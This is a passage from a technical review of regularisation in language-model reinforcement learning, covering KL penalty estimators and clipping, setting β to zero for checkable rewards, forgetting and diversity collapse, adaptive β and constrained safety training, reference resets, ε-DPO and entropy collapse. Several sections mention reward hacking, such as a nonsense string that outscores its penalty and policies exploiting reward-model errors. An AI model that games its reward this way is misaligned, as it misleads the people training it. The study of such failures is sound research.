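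Another way to control extreme values is to clip the log-ratio to ±τ. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse how this affects an estimate of the training objective. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the sampling error is proportional to 1 + 2βτ, so a lower τ reduces the noise. But clipping also changes the objective, by up to β times the average amount it cuts off, and more data doesn't remove that error.

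Balancing the two gives a rule for τ. With n prompts, K responses per prompt and a failure probability δ, the best threshold clips a fraction

2 × √( ln(4/δ) / 2n ) × ( 1 + 1/√K )

of the log-ratios. For 512 prompts, eight responses each and δ = 0.05, the rule clips the most extreme 18%. For 10,000 prompts it clips 4%. With 16 prompts or fewer, it sets τ to zero and removes the penalty altogether. This last result shows how cautious the rule is: it minimises an upper bound on the error, and the actual error may be much smaller. The analysis also concerns how accurately a batch measures the objective, which, as k2 and k3 show, is different from how well the resulting gradient trains the policy.

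Clipping can also weaken the protection against nonsense. At β = 0.01, the high-scoring string that Kwa and colleagues found gains 1.9 points but incurs a full penalty of 13.4 points. Clipping the whole-response log-ratio at τ = 100 limits the penalty to 1 point, so the string's gain exceeds its penalty.

### What the libraries do

An algorithm's name doesn't determine which penalty a run uses. Early RLHF put k1 in the reward, and GRPO put k3 in the loss. Tang and Munos say their criticisms may affect open-source projects including TRL and Open Instruct, which are both widely used.

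Shah and colleagues list the settings needed to use k1 in the reward. In VeRL and SkyRL, the user must enable KL in the reward and select k1 by name ("kl" in VeRL). In OpenRLHF, the user selects k1 and leaves the KL-loss option unset. Prime-RL appears to have removed its KL loss term entirely. These options can change between versions, so a reported β is hard to interpret without knowing which estimator was used and where it was applied.

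Changing where the penalty enters in an existing GRPO configuration changes the penalty's gradient. If the code divides rewards by their standard deviation, it also changes whether that division applies to the penalty. The old value of β is then a poor guide to the new one.

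## The reference penalty when answers can be checked

Since 2025, many recipes for training on checkable answers have set β to zero, so nothing in their objective ties the policy to the reference model. Their designers, only some of whom tested the choice, argue that a checking program stays accurate however far the policy drifts, that long reasoning moves the policy far from its starting point, and that a run without a reference model needs less memory.

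### The arguments for β = 0

Liu and colleagues argue that a learned reward model needs the penalty to keep the policy near the reward model's training data, where its scores are more accurate. A program that compares a final answer with a known solution doesn't need the penalty, they argue, because it is equally accurate on any text.

The program is accurate only about what it checks, though, so it accepts lucky guesses and correct numbers that follow faulty reasoning. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) left proofs and multiple-choice questions out of its training data because its simple rule could not grade them well. A reference penalty would do little to prevent lucky guesses, since the reference model makes them too.

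*DAPO* (2025) instead argues that the reference penalty is unnecessary because a model can diverge a great deal from its starting point as it learns long chains of reasoning. This doesn't quite follow, because the model might also drift further than it needs to.

The formula for the ideal policy suggests that the penalty should rarely prevent the policy from improving. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in 100 attempts. The nearest policy that always solves it is the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out, and its divergence from the reference is ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. At β = 0.04, an early default for GRPO, moving to that policy adds a penalty of 0.18 points and raises the average reward by 0.99.

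In real training, a policy that learns to write longer answers and check its work changes its style on every problem. If the change averages 0.01 nats per token, it adds up to 50 nats over 5,000 tokens. At β = 0.04 the penalty is 2 points, twice the largest possible reward, while at β = 0.001 it is only 0.05. This may be why engineers lowered β before they removed the penalty. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports that the usual value in GRPO work fell from 0.04 to 0.001 and then, in several projects, to zero.

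Dropping the reference penalty saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model. A reference model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 64 GB at 16-bit precision, and it has to process every response the policy writes.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor the DAPO team reports a test of β. *DAPO* lists the effects of the changes that raised its model's score from 30% to 50% on the 2024 AIME competition, but the list has no entry for the KL penalty. Other projects then dropped the penalty too, including *UloRL* (2025), which removes it "following DAPO". But *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), from the same month as *DAPO*, kept the penalty in its objective, and DeepSeek's team later used a corrected KL term for DeepSeek-V3.2.

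### Runs with and without the penalty

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, using a KL penalty in the reward, in the loss, or in neither. The run with no penalty had the highest average accuracy on two maths benchmarks and one science benchmark, and its responses grew the most in length. A Llama 3.1 model also did best without a KL loss. The paper shows these comparisons as training curves, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

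*AGPO* (2026) gives exact scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five maths benchmarks. It reports Pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, and Pass@256, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 256 attempts. Averaging the five gives:

| β | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.7 | 77.4 |
| 0.0005 | 43.0 | 77.1 |
| 0.001 | 42.5 | 77.0 |

Pass@1 fell slightly on all five benchmarks each time β rose. The method is a variant of GRPO that learns mostly from wrong answers, and the paper suggests that such training depends less on a KL penalty than GRPO or PPO does. But performance at β = 0 declined noticeably when training continued for hundreds of steps.

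*iGRPO* (2026) found only marginal gains from small positive values of β and set β to zero for simplicity. This fits Shah and colleagues' earlier finding that lower values worked better on fresh samples.

A larger penalty does not reliably make training more stable either. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared β = 0.001 with β = 0.04. With the smaller value, the model scored 56.3 against 53.9 on classifying images and 65.8 against 63.6 on answering questions about them, but slightly lower on a knowledge test. With β = 0.04, the model spent about 200 steps writing very long and often nonsensical responses before it recovered. GRPO's usual KL estimator can produce very large gradients, which may have contributed.

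*Where to Look* (2026) reports the opposite result for a model that explores a scene to reach a target viewpoint. After supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), the model succeeded 24.8% of the time. GRPO reduced this to 15.0% with β = 0.05 and to 9.4% with β = 0.01. GRPO was making the model worse, so a stronger penalty limited the damage.

### What still restrains the policy

Even with β set to zero, clipping is one of the things that can still restrain the policy. It matters in *DAPO*, which makes 16 updates on each batch of responses, but has no effect in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, which makes only one policy update per batch.

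The learning rate does more to limit how far the parameters move there. Both projects use 10⁻⁶, and Adam usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step. Over the 1,100 main steps of the 32-billion-parameter *Open-Reasoner-Zero* run, a parameter could therefore move by roughly 0.001 at most, and only if every step went in the same direction.

GRPO also restrains the policy because, at β = 0, a prompt whose answers are all correct causes no update. DAPO weakens this restraint by replacing such prompts with ones the policy still answers correctly only some of the time.

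In the sparse-reward experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO's error rose during training when it reused data with no penalty (β = 0). But β penalised distance from the policy that had generated the batch, and the models were trained from scratch with no reference model. The result supports limiting the size of each update but has little bearing on whether to keep a fixed reference.

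### Learning from the policy's own samples

The most important restraint may be the source of the training data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty, with dozens of settings. With GRPO, the model learned the new task while its scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. With supervised fine-tuning, improving on the new task brought substantial losses on those benchmarks, most of all when that task was maths.

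To find the cause, they used a small image classifier that they could train to convergence. They first trained it to recognise digits and clothing, then only to tell even digits from odd ones. The loss of accuracy on clothing, plotted against KL divergence from the starting model, followed the same curve for every training method. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models. They measured the divergence on the new task, with the two models in the opposite order from the usual penalty, but the usual order predicted forgetting almost as well.

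Supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the starting model's own predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that staying close to the starting model protects old skills. Reinforcement learning tends to stay close because it can only reinforce answers that the policy already gives.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards and under idealised conditions, training without a penalty converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting policy. The KL-penalised optimum approaches the same policy as β shrinks towards zero, so the starting policy would take the place of a reference model. The proof treats training as repeatedly filtering out wrong answers and refitting the policy to the rest. In the simplified analysis described earlier, ordinary gradient steps instead eventually put all the probability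 on the most common correct solution.

A small divergence does not guarantee variety either. In the earlier example, the reference model gives a wrong answer 70% of the time and two correct ones 25% and 5% of the time. Filtering out the wrong answer leaves the correct ones at 83% and 17%, with a divergence of 1.20 nats from the reference. Always giving the more common correct answer has only a slightly larger divergence, 1.39 nats.

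In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the KL penalty explains why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested them on the other tasks. On the puzzles, supervised fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered its average on the other tasks by 36.4. GRPO raised puzzle accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks.

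GRPO gave about the same balance of learning and forgetting with β = 0 as with β = 0.05, except when Llama was trained on instruction following. GRPO also caused the most forgetting in the larger Llama on that task, at 3.4 points, so the penalty may matter only when there is forgetting to prevent. Supervised fine-tuning on answers that the model regenerated at the start of each epoch caused little or no forgetting, which supports the emphasis on the policy's own samples. But divergence from the starting model did not always predict forgetting in these experiments.

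InstructGPT also learned from its own samples and had a KL penalty, but it still lost much of its reading comprehension. Sampling from the current policy is therefore not always enough to prevent such losses. The cause is hard to isolate because InstructGPT used a learned reward and differed from these newer runs in other ways.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a bound on how much a model can forget. For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss on an earlier task is at most

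√(D/2),

where D is the divergence between the old and new policies over whole responses to the earlier task's prompts. To guarantee a loss of no more than 10 percentage points, D must be at most 0.02 nats, or 0.00002 nats per token for a 1,000-token response. Above 2 nats the bound permits a complete loss. An ordinary KL penalty offers no such guarantee even when it is strong, because it measures divergence on the new task's prompts.

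### Diversity and overtraining

Single-attempt accuracy can hide a loss of variety. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs with β = 0. Between epochs 5 and 20, average Pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

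They blame updates on problems that the model can already solve. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is

1 − (1 − p)²⁵⁶.

Pass@256 is already 99.4% when p, the chance that a single sample is correct, is 2%. It can therefore barely improve on a problem where even one answer in a group of eight is correct, but the updates continue to concentrate probability on the solutions the policy samples most.

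Stopping earlier avoids part of the loss. The table shows results for a variant of the training that puts more weight on wrong answers.

| Training | MinervaMath Pass@1 | MinervaMath Pass@256 | OlympiadBench Pass@1 | OlympiadBench Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 80.9 | 28.5 | 78.5 |
| 5 epochs | 36.0 | 79.4 | 36.3 | 77.4 |
| 10 epochs | 37.6 | 78.3 | 37.3 | 74.9 |
| 20 epochs | 38.9 | 77.9 | 38.5 | 73.7 |

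On MinervaMath, five epochs produced 80% of the eventual gain in Pass@1 and half of the loss in Pass@256. The team's own method, which concentrates updates on problems with few or no correct answers, reached 37.1% Pass@1 and 81.1% Pass@256, so it kept answers varied without a reference model. All these runs had β = 0, so they don't show whether a reference penalty would have worked as well.

*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) compares replay, which trains again on the policy's earlier successes, with standard training and with reference penalties of β = 0.001 and β = 0.01. On maths, where the starting model had many problems left to solve, both penalties limited the policy's gains, and it permanently lost more solutions than with replay. Replay finished ahead on both Pass@1 and Pass@64. On coding, the starting model could already solve nearly every problem within 64 attempts.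 The stronger penalty preserved most of that ability, but the policy improved much less than with replay.

The difference makes sense, because a fixed reference model can only preserve what the policy could do at the start, and it discourages skills the policy acquires later. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes keeping a reference term but changing the divergence, for instance by swapping the two models' places in it. The swapped divergence becomes very large if the policy stops giving an answer that the reference model often gives, so it protects variety more directly than the usual one.

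### When a penalty still has a use

One reason to keep a small β is to stabilise training on stale data, as Shah and colleagues found it did in their asynchronous runs. Another is to preserve skills that the new training does not exercise. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a modified KL penalty to preserve a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's maths ability while it trains on chat. Of the three coefficients tried, 0.1 preserved too little maths ability and 10 limited learning on chat, so the paper uses 1. These values are for the modified penalty and don't carry over to an ordinary β.

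The accuracy argument for β = 0 also weakens when a program can check only part of what matters. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* trains a question-answering system to give matching answers to different wordings of a question. A policy could earn that reward with answers that are consistently wrong or empty. For short answers, the reward also includes a comparison with the correct answer, and training works at β = 0. On one set of trivia questions, training did not collapse even with the consistency reward alone.

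The paper uses β = 0.05 for long answers, which have no reference solution to compare against. The consistency reward always rises as β falls, so it can't be used to choose β. The paper recommends choosing β by having a language model judge accuracy on a small set of held-out questions, and raising β if answers get shorter, become repetitive, or become more consistent but less accurate.

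## Adjusting the reference penalty during training

Even with a fixed β, the policy's final divergence from the reference model depends on the scale of the reward, the length of training and the random seed. Some projects therefore choose a target divergence and adjust β during training to reach it. Others keep β constant and replace the reference model from time to time, or change the strength of the penalty after training.

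### A controller for β

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they set a target divergence and adjusted β at each update:

e = clip( (KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2 ),

β ← β (1 + 0.1e).

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 12. The relative error is 1, which clipping reduces to 0.2, so β grows by 2%. It grows by the same 2% whenever the policy is at 7.2 nats or more. At that rate β takes 35 updates to double and 116 to grow tenfold. In Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments, 35 batches made up less than 2% of a run. In a run of 100 updates, β can grow at most about sevenfold, so its starting value still matters.

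The rule also tends to overshoot. β keeps rising while the divergence is above the target, so it peaks just as the divergence returns to the target, and then falls as slowly as it rose. In the simplified model used earlier for Gao and colleagues' results, a β twice as large as the one that holds the divergence at the target would pull the divergence towards a quarter of the target.

Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, report a run in which the controller may have reacted too late. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with an initial β of 0.05, and the reward began to fall midway through training. By their account, the policy had moved so far from the initial model that the penalty outweighed the reward. Without the penalty, PPO reached a higher reward but diverged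 much further from the initial model.

The comparison used one seed and had no run with a fixed β, so it doesn't separate the effect of the controller from that of the penalty. A controller should also move a policy that is well past its target back toward it, which loses some reward. PPO was more stable with larger models. At 6 billion parameters, it controlled the divergence slightly better than Zhu and colleagues' own method, which uses a fixed coefficient.

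### β as the price of a limit

The controller approximates a standard method for constrained optimisation. Suppose the aim is the highest average reward at a divergence of no more than D nats. The method of Lagrange multipliers puts a price on divergence and solves

min over β ≥ 0 of max over π of [ average reward − β (KL − D) ].

For a given β, the inner problem is the usual RLHF objective, because βD is the same for every policy. The outer problem raises β when the divergence exceeds the limit D and lowers it otherwise, down to zero if the limit makes no difference. Engineers can adjust the entropy coefficient α in the same way to reach a target entropy.

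In the earlier example with three responses, a limit of 0.25 nats gives the same best policy as β = 1, and a limit of 1.11 nats gives the same best policy as β = 0.5. Doubling every reward at a fixed β of 1 would increase the best policy's divergence from the reference from 0.25 to 1.11 nats. Under a limit of 0.25 nats, the best policy would stay the same and the multiplier would double to 2. A limit in nats is therefore easier to carry over to a new reward model than β is.

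A KL target does not carry over easily between tasks. Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 8 nats for 24-token continuations, or a third of a nat per token. Zhu and colleagues used 6 nats for answers of up to 128 tokens, or about a twentieth of a nat per token at full length. Long chains of reasoning need a much larger total. The right target also depends on how soon the reward model becomes unreliable. A controller lowers β whenever the KL is below the target, which pushes the KL up to the target even if the last few nats come only from exploiting the reward model's errors.

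### Limits on other rewards

The same method can limit quantities other than divergence. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues apply it to rewards that combine several reward models in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024). They train the policy to raise each model's score only up to a chosen value, called a proxy point, beyond which a higher score no longer means better text. The weights on the reward models are Lagrange multipliers, which change during training.

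Dai and colleagues reimplemented this method as a baseline for BSPO, with a single reward model and a multiplier between −1 and 1. The original method uses tanh to keep multipliers in that range. Dai and colleagues found that this made the multiplier react too slowly, so it stayed high long after the score had reached the proxy point. They replaced tanh with clipping. The delay occurs because tanh flattens near −1 and 1. When the multiplier is 0.9, a small change in the underlying variable moves it only 19% as much as when it is 0.

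A proxy point has a clearer meaning than β, but finding one takes work. To find one, Dai and colleagues trained PPO without a KL penalty and plotted the reward model's score against a gold model's. Anyone who has done this could keep the best checkpoint, so the constraint is most useful when several reward models interact or when the proxy points also apply to later runs. Moskovitz and colleagues also propose finding the points within a single run, with a gradient-free optimiser.

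Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, put a limit on harm. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the team trained a reward model on the first ranking and a cost model on the second. Harmful responses have a positive cost. The policy maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on the average cost, and the multiplier μ on the cost follows

ln μ ← ln μ + η μ (average cost − limit).

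In the first round, μ started at 1, the limit was 0 and the step size η was 0.01. At that starting value, an average cost of 2 would raise μ by 2% per update, the fastest rate of Ziegler and colleagues' controller. At μ = 2, the same cost would raise it by 4%.

This multiplier also changes the effective KL coefficient. The code subtracts half of the KL penalty from the reward and adds the other half to the cost, then divides the combined objective by 1 + μ. With β = 0.1, the policy maximises

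(reward − μ × cost)/(1 + μ) − 0.05 × KL.

The KL coefficient relative to the helpfulness reward is 0.05(1 + μ), so the reference penalty gets relatively stronger as μ rises, even though the configured β never changes. The coefficient is 0.10 at μ = 1 and 0.25 at μ = 4.

Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the team's test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. Each round used new preference data, and the later rounds added adversarial prompts, so the multiplier explains only part of the improvement. The team compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one goal while worsening the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the learned multiplier, according to GPT-4.

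If μ settles at some value, a run with the weight fixed at that value has the same ideal policy. The result therefore means either that the best fixed weight was not among the seven, or that varying the weight helped the policy get closer to its ideal.

### Fixed penalties or learned multipliers

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue for a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

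average reward − μ × max(0, average cost − limit).

They use μ = 20. This penalty is zero for any batch whose average cost is within the limit, whereas the fixed weights in the Safe RLHF experiments penalised cost even when the policy was already safe. The weight therefore still adapts, switching between 0 and 20. If 30% of batches exceed the limit, the average weight on the cost is 6. In the ideal case, any μ above the correct Lagrange multiplier gives the same policy, so μ should need less precise tuning than an ordinary fixed weight.

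Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if μ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward. The proof assumes that the best policy within the limit has an average reward of at least zero. If rewards can be as low as −R, μ must be twice as large for the same argument to hold. The guarantee is also loose at practical settings. For rewards between 0 and 5, μ = 20 allows an excess of 0.25 on a cost scale from 0 to 1. Like a learned multiplier, the penalty limits only the average cost, so individual responses can still be harmful.

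The experiments changed both the cost model and the penalty, but they covered all four combinations, using 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to get harmful answers. WildGuard is a separate safety classifier.

| Cost model | Weight on cost | Safe, human judges (%) | Safe and helpful, human judges (%) | Safe, WildGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Learned | 57.0 | 47.0 | 53.0 |
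| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5 | 62.5 | 63.5 |
| New | Learned | 71.0 | 64.5 | 68.0 |
| New | Fixed penalty | 91.5 | 85.5 | 93.5 |

The fixed penalty did better than the learned multiplier with both cost models. But in the setup with the learned multiplier and the old cost model, replacing the cost model improved safety more than replacing the multiplier with the fixed penalty. An accurate measure of harm may therefore matter at least as much as the rule that sets its weight.

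The results may also reflect a stronger penalty. When Pandit and colleagues let the multiplier vary between 3 and 10 in another test, many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. A fixed penalty of 30 made every response safe but many of them less helpful. A fair test would let the learned multiplier reach 20 as well. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the best μ depends on the task and list stable adaptive methods as future work.

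They also object that learned multipliers guarantee safety only on average over training, which is little help to someone who deploys the final model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this with a modified multiplier update that makes the final policy converge.

The reference penalty makes the multiplier μ easier to find. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) considers the case where a second reward has to reach a minimum average. For each μ, the ideal policy has the usual closed form, and raising μ increases the average of the second reward at a rate equal to its variance divided by β. The average therefore never falls as μ rises, so simple updates can find the right μ.

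The paper tests this on 74,000 training examples with two candidate responses each, maximising safety subject to a minimum helpfulness score. The reference policy missed the minimum by 0.2394 points, and the final policy missed it by 0.0006. With only two candidates, the code can compute the ideal policy exactly for each μ. But a language model takes many updates to adjust to a new μ, and this delay probably causes much of the instability that Pandit and colleagues describe.

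### Replacing the reference model

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), standard training on checkable answers stalls after a few hundred steps because the policy's accumulated divergence from the fixed reference model dominates the objective. Prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), introduced in 2025, avoids this by periodically replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy.

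*Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses the same technique. It keeps a KL penalty because it prevented entropy collapse more reliably than either DAPO's changes or adjusting the sampling temperature. It also restarts the optimiser at each reset. This probably helps because Adam's running average of squared gradients would otherwise still include gradients from the old penalty and keep the updates small.

Resets change the meaning of β. If training reaches the ideal policy before the first reset, the new reference model is proportional to π₀ exp(r/β). The next round multiplies this by exp(r/β) again, so after n rounds the policy is

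πₙ ∝ π₀ exp( n r/β ).

This is the ideal policy for a coefficient of β/n and the original reference model. In the three-response example, two rounds at β = 1 lead to the ideal policy for β = 0.5. That policy is 1.11 nats from the original model but only 0.28 nats from the new reference model, so logging only the distance from the current reference model leaves out most of the drift.

The interval between resets of the reference model is a second setting alongside β. With frequent resets, the penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it eventually goes. The interval is not obviously easier to choose than β, although a team can wait to reset until progress slows.

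The formula suggests that lowering β to β/i in round i, while keeping the original reference model, should work as well as resets. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this with a learned reward model. The schedule did notably better than a fixed β, but resets did better still. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the policy near the good region it found in the previous round, which a falling β does not ensure. Incomplete training may also contribute, since the two methods are equivalent only if every round converges. Taking more steps between resets gave a better gold score for the same divergence, but required more computation.

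After a reset, however, the penalty no longer protects abilities that the policy has already lost, and if the policy has learned to exploit the reward model, the penalty now discourages it from stopping. These risks are smaller with checkable rewards or fresh human data. Safe RLHF also replaced its reference model in every round, but the team collected new human judgements of the latest policy's responses and retrained the reward and cost models.

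### A separate β for each preference pair

DPO normally uses one β for every preference pair. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han et al., 2025) proposes ε-DPO, which gives each pair a coefficient of β/(1+ε), β or β/(1−ε). This ε is unrelated to PPO's clipping range. If a slightly smaller β would increase the policy's log-odds of the preferred response and a slightly larger one would decrease them, the pair gets the smaller value. If these effects are reversed, it gets the larger value. Otherwise it keeps β. The average coefficient across the batch then becomes β for the next step.

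The method estimates the effect of a different β from the outputs of the policy and the reference model, which DPO computes anyway. Apart from a correction for normalising each token's probabilities, the log-odds at β/(1+ε) are

log-odds under the policy + ε × (log-odds under the policy − log-odds under the reference model).

The test therefore roughly checks whether the policy separates the two responses better than the reference model does. If so, the pair gets a smaller β. Pairs that the policy still separates poorly get a larger β, which strengthens their gradient. An earlier method, β-DPO, instead uses a larger β when the policy already separates the responses widely, though it sets one β for the whole batch.

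The table shows win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on two chatbot benchmarks. TR-DPO updates the reference model during DPO training, either by replacing it at intervals or by gradually merging in the policy's weights.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| β-DPO | 43.4 | 38.2 | – |
| TR-DPO, replacement | 42.8 | 47.2 | 32.4 |
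| TR-DPO, merging | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| ε-DPO | 46.4 | 44.9 | 36.7 |

Lee and colleagues took the scores for the other methods from earlier papers, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gaps. In their own comparison, which used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and four values of β, TR-DPO moved further from the original model than ε-DPO and performed worse at the same divergence.

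ε controls how fast β changes but not where it ends up. With ε = 0.01, β would halve in 70 steps if every pair qualified for the smaller value. There is no target, so the result still depends on the starting β and the length of training. A larger ε made both divergence and performance rise faster, but performance tended to be lower at the start of training. ε-DPO therefore adds a setting without removing the need to choose β.

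### Changing β after training

ε-DPO's estimate comes from *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024), in which Tianlin Liu and colleagues show how to change the strength of the penalty while the model generates text. Lee and colleagues restate the result. If π*_β is the ideal policy for β, the ideal policy for β/m is

π*_(β/m) ∝ π₀^(1−m) × (π*_β)^m.

Setting m = 0 gives the reference model, and m = 1 gives the trained policy. Values between 0 and 1 correspond to a stronger penalty than the one used in training, and values above 1 to a weaker one. In the three-response example, the ideal policy for β = 0.5 is 0.13/0.35/0.52 and the reference model is 0.70/0.25/0.05. For m = 0.5, we multiply the two probabilities for each response, take the square root, and rescale the results to sum to 1. This gives 0.40/0.39/0.21, which is the ideal policy for β = 1.

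For a language model, the method mixes the two models' logits at each token, with weight m on the trained policy and 1 − m on the reference model. This is an approximation, because the exact probability of a token also depends on what could follow it. Suppose both models start with A or B equally often and have the same probabilities for what follows A. After B, the reference model splits 50/50 between two continuations and the trained policy splits 90/10. At m = 0.5, the exact probability of starting with A is 52.8%, but token-by-token mixing gives 50%. Such errors can build up over a long response.

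The formula also assumes that training reached the ideal policy for its β. Real runs usually end before reaching it, so mixing with m = 2 does not produce the same policy as training with half the β, and it can exaggerate the trained policy's flaws.

Even so, m is much easier to choose than β, because trying a new value requires only new samples, not another training run. But two models have to process every token. A team can avoid this in deployment by using the mixture to find a promising β and then training a single model with it.

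## The entropy coefficient

The entropy coefficient α controls the size of the bonus the policy receives for spreading its probability over several possible next tokens. It is harder to set than β because the entropy bonus doesn't use a reference model, so it rewards spreading probability to nonsensical tokens as much as to sensible ones.

### From games to language

In games and robotics, a policy often starts random and learns only from the actions it tries. If it finds a mediocre action early, training reinforces that action and the policy may never discover a better one. Standard algorithms such as PPO and soft actor-critic counter this with an entropy bonus. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) states that a constant coefficient is often enough for these tasks, which typically have at most hundreds of actions and steps.

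Early RLHF had less need for a separate entropy bonus because a pretrained model already writes well and, as Ziegler and colleagues noted, the KL penalty contains an entropy bonus of weight β. The standard implementation therefore dropped the separate term, as Padula and Soemers (2024) explain in *Exploring RL-based LLM Training for Formal Language Tasks with Programmed Rewards*. When they restored it for a GPT-2 model that writes positive film reviews, a larger coefficient α raised entropy as intended but appeared to lower the reward.

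They had more success with a bonus on the entropy of the average next-token distribution across a batch. This bonus lets the policy be certain at every position, as long as it chooses different tokens at different positions. The bonus raised this entropy with no substantial loss of reward.

Many recipes for training on tasks with checkable answers set β to zero, which also removes the entropy bonus inside the KL penalty. Nothing in the objective then rewards the policy for spreading probability across different outputs.

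### How entropy collapses

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that without intervention, entropy dropped sharply early in training, known as entropy collapse, and performance then levelled off. They trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. They report that in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the policies lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual performance gain.

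They fitted the relation between the two with

R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where R is the validation score, H is the policy's entropy, and a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. As entropy runs out, the score approaches a ceiling of b − a. The two percentages are consistent with this curve. A run that starts at 0.3 nats and ends near zero should make 76% of its gain while losing the first 73% of its entropy. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the next 200 with an error of about 1%. For a given model size, a and b were also the same for all three algorithms, so switching algorithms did not raise the ceiling.

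The fall in entropy comes from the relation between a token's probability and its advantage. Lu (2025), in *Entropy Control in LLM-RL*, a survey of this research, gives Cui and colleagues' formula for one update at one position:

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov( log π, π × A ).

Here η is the step size, A is the advantage, and the covariance is over the tokens the policy might sample. When likely tokens have high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

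Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, break this down by token. Raising the logit of one token with probability p, and no others, lowers entropy if p is above exp(−H) and raises it if p is below. A GRPO update also lowers the logits of the other tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. For that case they define a score for each token,

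S = p (H + log p),

and show that

change in entropy ≈ −η A ( S − average S ).

If three possible next tokens, A, B and C, have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the entropy H is 0.75 nats and the threshold exp(−H) is 0.47, so only A is above it. The table gives the change in entropy for η = 1. The third column assumes that the policy has sampled the token with an advantage of 1. The last column assumes that only this token earns a reward of 1, and averages the change over all three tokens the policy might sample.

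| Token | Probability | Change after rewarding one sample | Average change if only this token is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −0.13 | −0.089 |
| B | 0.25 | +0.31 | +0.076 |
| C | 0.05 | +0.26 | +0.013 |

Cui and colleagues' covariance formula gives the same averages. Rewarding C raises entropy, but the policy samples C so rarely that the average rise is only a seventh of the fall that rewarding A would cause. If advantages were unrelated to probabilities, these effects would cancel. But a pretrained model's most probable token is usually a good one, and Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

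Entropy collapse also nearly stops learning. For an idealised policy with a separate score for every token in every context, Shen proves that the gradient of the reward is at most twice the entropy of the whole response. A policy with almost no entropy therefore learns almost nothing, whether its answers are right or wrong.

### Why a fixed coefficient fails

The size of the vocabulary is one reason. Suppose that exactly one of 100,000 tokens is correct and earns a reward of 1, with β = 0. At α = 0.05, the ideal policy picks the correct token 99.98% of the time, so the bonus preserves almost no exploration. At α = 0.1, it picks that token only 18% of the time. For a ten-token response with one correct version, the same switch from mostly correct to mostly wrong happens near α = 0.009. Only a narrow range of α separates a bonus that has almost no effect from one that causes an entropy explosion,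 in which the policy drifts towards random tokens.

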